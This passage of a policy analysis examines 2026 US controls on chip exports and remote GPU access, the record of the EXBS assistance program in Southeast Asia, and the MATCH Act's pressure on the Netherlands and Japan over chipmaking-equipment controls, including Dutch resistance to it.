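The rule's worldwide controls on data centers target remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance," equal to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The controls cover customers headquartered in any country under an American arms embargo, including China, but apply only if the exporter knows how the data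 center will be used. Data centers that pool their resources over a network count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading its chips among several buildings. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, so the details may change.

EXBS was poorly suited to controlling remote access. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, no goods cross the border for a customs officer to inspect. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced a bill on the subject in 2025, argued that American controls on physical exports did not apply to such rentals.

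The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, drew attention just before the rule appeared. Megaspeed gives Chinese companies remote access to computing power in Southeast Asian data centers, and is under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and that its agents inspected Megaspeed sites with Singapore's police in June 2025. No State Department officials are known to have worked with the police on the case. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers sent through its territory to Malaysia.

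Singapore's government responded to the rule by defending its record. A spokesperson said the country did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). The government was also discussing the rule's details with American officials.

Two of the five countries, Indonesia and Malaysia, were among the four that Kang named in 2024 as key partners in protecting chip technology. Nearly three years later, BIS evidently did not consider the two countries' own controls sufficient. But this is weak evidence that the assistance failed, because the rule's exemption for American-owned recipients suggests that BIS worried about who would receive the chips as well as local enforcement. The region's data center industry is also booming, as CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) notes, so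 more chips could be at risk of diversion even if controls have improved.

The other two partners, the Philippines and Vietnam, are not among the five, but that does not show that the assistance succeeded there. Vietnam may not have needed separate mention, because the rule also restores license requirements for three groups of countries that BIS already considered risky, and Vietnam was in one of those groups when BIS extended chip licensing to them in 2023. Five months before the rule, the State Department's *EXBS Legal & Regulatory Support* (2026) warned that "weak or incomplete" controls in the Philippines, Malaysia and Cambodia could allow diversion.

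### Has anyone measured the results?

The only published measure of EXBS's outcomes appears to be the White House review's count of countries whose export controls had reached international standards. These countries "graduated" and stopped receiving help. Twelve had done so by about 2007, and the White House rated the program "Effective." But all twelve, from Poland to Malta, joined the European Union in 2004 or 2007, and EU members must apply its common export control rules, while Southeast Asian governments face no comparable requirement. The twelve would have had to improve their systems even without American help, so the count is weak evidence of what EXBS contributed.

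Later audits mainly covered management. In *AUD-SI-15-23-08*, the State Department's inspector general recommended that EXBS staff monitor how recipients used donated equipment. The inspector general also told the office to keep complete central files. Any later evaluation needs both, since nobody can judge whether a cargo scanner helped without knowing whether customs officers used it.

A more recent audit, the State Department OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation* (2024), examined ISN's aid to Ukraine and neighboring countries, worth more than $82 million. It found that ISN had generally followed the rules, but that recipients' progress reports did not compare results with goals. The audit did not cover chips or Southeast Asia, but if ISN accepted similar reports from its chip projects, it would have had trouble telling which projects worked.

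No public evaluation shows whether EXBS has reduced chip diversion. One would be difficult to carry out because successful smuggling stays hidden, and seizures can rise either because officers have improved or because more people are smuggling. It would be more practical to assess each country before and after it receives help, and to compare it with similar countries that received none. EXBS was looking for better measures in 2024, when it asked six students at American University (2024) to identify ways of assessing border security in partner countries.

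## What does Washington still want from the Netherlands and Japan, and how have they answered?

The Netherlands and Japan now require licenses for much of the chipmaking equipment that the United States restricts. Washington also wants both governments to block sales of older immersion lithography machines, stop their companies from maintaining machines already in China's advanced factories, and cut off the supply of parts. In April 2026 members of Congress put these demands into a bill, the MATCH Act, which would extend American controls to allied companies if their governments did not comply. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. The Dutch government has openly fought the MATCH Act, while Japan has been much quieter.

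### The gaps in allied controls

Servicing is probably the most important gap between American and allied controls. As ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains, the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are barred from servicing equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service their machines there, even ones they can no longer sell. Both keep full-time staff at the factories to calibrate the tools and replace worn parts. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without this help.

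Another complaint concerns older immersion scanners. Since 2024 the Dutch have required a license for models with an overlay of up to 2.40 nm, which leaves out the least precise ones. The Dutch minister can still approve the sale of a covered model to a factory that seems harmless. The bill's sponsors want a policy of refusal for every immersion machine.

Washington also wants more controls to cover the whole of China. Many current restrictions depend on which factory is buying, so a Chinese chipmaker can order a machine for an old plant and later move it to an advanced one. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that lawmakers have raised this risk. With a countrywide control, officials would not have to guess where a machine will end up, but it would also stop sales to factories that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances.

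The last gap is in components. Chinese toolmakers such as NAURA and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment are trying to replace foreign machines with their own, and can use foreign parts to build them. If the allies restrict only finished machines, their suppliers can still help Chinese toolmakers build competing ones.

### Did allied companies take American orders?

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, warned against "backfilling", in which foreign companies take orders that American companies had to give up. The complaint is plausible, but the figures used to support it are weaker than they look.

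China spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking tools in 2024, or 39 percent of the main suppliers' revenue, according to House Select Committee figures in NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*. A very large trade therefore continued despite the controls. Because the total includes sales by American companies, it can't be used to tell which suppliers took orders from others. American toolmakers still had a combined $19 billion of revenue from China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so they had not lost the market, though they might have sold more without the controls.

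ASML earned €27 billion in China over three years, between 26 and 36 percent of its total revenue, according to figures from the Dutch broadcaster NOS in NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Few of these sales can have been orders that an American company lost, because American companies don't make lithography scanners. Tokyo Electron would be a better test, because its etching and deposition tools compete directly with American ones. Showing backfilling would require comparing its sales to particular Chinese factories before and after American companies had to leave them.

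The allies permit servicing work that the United States forbids, but the value of that work is uncertain. ChinaTalk says that servicing tools in China brings in as much as 25 percent of a company's income. If that figure covers servicing alone, it can't be right for ASML this year, because the company expects all its Chinese business to provide only about 20 percent of revenue.

### What the MATCH Act would do

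Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the House bill on April 2, 2026, with sponsors from both parties. The original text of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets a timetable that starts the day the bill becomes law.

American officials would have to begin negotiating with the allies at once. Within 60 days they would give Congress a list of the machines and Chinese factories concerned. By day 90 they would brief the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees on the talks, including what incentives might persuade the allies. By day 150 they would have to certify that every allied supplier country had adopted the controls, or name those that had not. They would then have to issue regulations applying American controls to exports from the countries they named.

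The officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but only if the Secretaries of Defense and Energy agreed and at least one ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" toward matching controls.

Even the extended timetable is tight. After the January 2023 understanding, Japan took about six months to bring its controls into force and the Netherlands about seven. Both would have missed a 150-day deadline but met a 240-day one. But the Dutch can move quickly when they want to, as they did in 2024, when they enforced their extension the day after publishing it.

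The list of machines would include all immersion scanners, every machine that already needs an American license for export to China, and certain tools for etching and depositing materials. Officials would add any other tool that China could not yet mass-produce at close to the market leader's quality. The bill would exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of the South Korean memory makers.

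Stricter rules would apply to "covered facilities", which include advanced chip factories, Chinese toolmakers, and any plant that Huawei, Hua Hong or one of several other named Chinese chipmakers owns or has ever owned. Officials would have to refuse licenses for almost any equipment or servicing at these facilities. Because the definition covers the named chipmakers' older plants, the rules would affect many factories that have nothing to do with AI.

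The legal basis would again be the foreign direct product rule. A foreign machine could also fall under American law if it contained any controlled American content. BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan from its December 2024 rule because their governments had the authority to control the key machines. Under the MATCH Act, they would also have to use that authority as Washington wished.

Under the original text, an uncooperative government would lose control over its own companies' exports but would not face sanctions. The text creates no new fines, but a company that defied the American rules could face penalties under existing export law, which ChinaTalk says could in theory include fines, seized assets and the loss of access to American technology. An ally could end the American controls by adopting its own, but officials would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the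 ally had materially weakened its rules. The law would expire after five years, so ChinaTalk's description of the resulting controls as "almost immutable" goes too far.

The bill would make the Secretary of State and the head of BIS jointly responsible for the list of machines, the diplomacy, the certification, any extension and the decision to lift controls. BIS therefore could not declare that talks had failed without State's agreement. This would give State a stronger position than it has under the November 2026 rule, which lets Commerce consult the national security adviser instead. The Secretary could delegate the work to anyone in the department, and the bill does not mention Under Secretary (T) or ACN.

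State's role may be different in the final version of the bill. Tom's Hardware describes a process in which five agencies, including State, identify the equipment, but only Commerce negotiates with the allies. The House committee also replaced the original text before approving the bill, and negotiators have changed it since.

### The bill's progress and the administration's position

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 36 to 8 on April 22, according to wtfvote.us' *MATCH Act*. As a concession, its sponsors had already dropped a countrywide ban on tools for cryogenic etching, which cuts deep, narrow holes in very cold wafers, but kept the restrictions on particular Chinese chipmakers, Tom's Hardware reported. The Senate version puts more emphasis on positive incentives for allies, though ChinaTalk found the two versions the same in substance.

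In July senators put the bill and two others into a package of amendments to the annual defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of AI chips to China, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track chips abroad. The last obstacle was Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He first endorsed the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

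*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve adding the three bills to the defense bill, and that leaders expected to release the full text within days. Both chambers must still vote on it and the president must sign it. But Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the MATCH Act now has a good chance of becoming law.

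The negotiators also softened the provision that worries ASML most. Companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, but officials would no longer have to refuse it, as the original bill required. The effect will depend on how readily Washington grants it. If Washington treats these requests like other license applications, State will make a recommendation on each one.

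The administration's own position is unclear. It had not stated a public view by mid-July, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article that Senator Jim Banks' office republished, and it does not appear to have taken a clear one since. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick accused ASML of letting one of its most advanced machines reach China. ASML denied this, and nobody has published evidence for it. Yet the administration had left the controls on chipmaking equipment largely unchanged since taking office and, according to ChinaTalk, had considered loosening some chip controls.

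An administration that wants good relations with Beijing might still find the law useful because, as ChinaTalk points out, officials could tell China that Congress had left them no choice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has thanked Congress for giving him this kind of cover on another bill. Officials could also enforce the law loosely, so its passage wouldn't determine how hard Washington presses the allies.

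### The Dutch answer

The Dutch government objects most to the bill's reach beyond American borders. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma went to Washington in June 2026 to argue against it, the second such visit by Dutch ministers in a few months. He said export control works best "when countries cooperate out of conviction" and that coercion makes cooperation very difficult. He also said the matter concerned the core of the Dutch economy and was for the Dutch to decide.

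By November the Dutch government's language was sharper, with the foreign ministry calling extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Members of parliament backed the government, and some called for protective measures at the European level, according to the Chinese site 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), which cited the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes. One candidate would be the EU's 2023 anti-coercion regulation, which allows trade restrictions against a country that uses economic pressure to change European policy. Using it would require support from other EU governments, many of which have less at stake than the Dutch.

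In early December the Dutch parliament took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress about the MATCH Act. It argued that the bill could undermine the technological lead Washington wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten, who was seeking European support, called the bill "extremely unwise" beside President Emmanuel Macron in Paris.

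The Dutch have a commercial interest in the outcome. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) cites a Financieele Dagblad estimate that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals develop their own machines faster. His company's potential losses give him a reason to oppose the law, but his argument could still be right.

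The government also has a practical argument against making ASML stop servicing its machines in China. When China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips in 2025, car factories in many countries soon ran short of them. Gore-Langton (2026) suggests in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that a halt to ASML's servicing could spread shortages in a similar way. The original bill was open to this objection because it covered the older plants of large Chinese chipmakers. The softer version weakens the objection because officials could let ASML keep servicing plants that make ordinary chips.

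### Japan and Pax Silica

Japan's position is much harder to establish. Its government does not appear to have publicly supported or opposed the bill, although Tokyo Electron would be among the companies most affected. The government may be negotiating in private or content to let the Dutch do the arguing. It also said little after the January 2023 understanding, so its silence is poor evidence that it would go along with the bill.

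Both countries have joined a separate American project, Pax Silica, which aims to coordinate chip and AI supply chains so that members depend less on China. The State Department launched it in December 2025 under Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary for Economic Affairs, whose officials work outside T and its nonproliferation bureau.

Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia joined before the Dutch, who attended the launch but held off signing. Sjoerdsma signed on June 23, 2026, the same day as the European Commission, because his government wanted to move together with its European partners. He was in Washington mainly to lobby against the MATCH Act. Gore-Langton reports that the Dutch cabinet hoped its reputation as a reliable partner would convince Congress that the existing restrictions on ASML were enough. Judging by what happened in December, this did not work.

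Pax Silica nevertheless shows that the Dutch will cooperate to reduce dependence on China when they can choose the terms. It also puts State in an awkward position, because one part of the department has been recruiting the allies into a voluntary partnership, and the Secretary may have to help impose controls on them if the bill passes.

### Compulsion or agreement?

Supporters of compulsion can argue that Washington has already tried persuasion. It has been negotiating with both governments since the Biden administration, yet four years after the first American rules, allied engineers still maintain machines in advanced Chinese factories. ChinaTalk adds that the allies have tolerated worse from Washington, including threats to annex Greenland, and that both have implicitly accepted the foreign direct product rule as a way to stop smuggling. But accepting the rule for that purpose is a much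 smaller concession than letting another government decide what a country's largest company may sell.

In the best-known precedent, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries in 1982 to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act is different because it follows years of talks and threatens particular companies, whereas Europeans saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security. The Dutch would dispute the contrast over vital interests, given Sjoerdsma's remark about the core of their economy. Still, ASML depends on American technology, so it would find an American order much harder to ignore.

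Compulsion might also achieve less than its supporters expect. Most of the engineers who service ASML and Tokyo Electron machines in China are Chinese, and many could keep doing that work for a new employer. Parts would be harder to replace, but unauthorized suppliers are common, and a Chinese company, RSLaser, might be able to supply the light sources for lithography machines. Chinese toolmakers are already at or near the level that advanced chips require in etching and deposition, but they are much further behind in lithography. According to ChinaTalk, losing ASML's machines could hold back advanced Chinese chipmaking for years.

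Most of what Washington would gain by compelling the allies would therefore come from the Netherlands, whose government is resisting most openly. China might also retaliate, and some of the harm would probably fall on the allies. In July Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Washington would be better off with an agreement, if it can get one, because Dutch and Japanese officials can see their companies' contracts and service records in a way that American officials cannot. The threat in the bill may help produce one, and would be most useful if it led the allies to tighten their own rules before the deadline. The change to the servicing clause makes that easier. If Washington had to carry out the threat, it would rely on resentful governments to help enforce it.

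Washington has also weakened its own case. In January 2026 the administration eased its rules so that Nvidia could apply to sell China the H200, a powerful AI chip one generation behind its best. A House committee responded that month by approving a bill to give Congress oversight of such sales. Bloomberg Government expected the move to cause a rift with the administration (*House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win*, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that the new rule's safeguards would not stop China's military from using the chips, according to Lawfare. McGuire also supports the MATCH Act, so he wants the same restraint from American companies as from allied ones.

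The allies could fairly ask why ASML should give up Chinese customers while Nvidia was seeking them, though the Dutch objections reported in the press are about sovereignty and coercion. Washington could answer that a chip wears out or becomes obsolete, while a chipmaking machine lets China make chips for years. The difference is real, but it would not persuade a Dutch minister who suspected that American commercial interests came first. The inconsistency has since narrowed. Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under the licenses, and the defense bill would ban sales of its newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The bill would still allow some sales of less advanced chips, but Congress would have 30 days to block a license.
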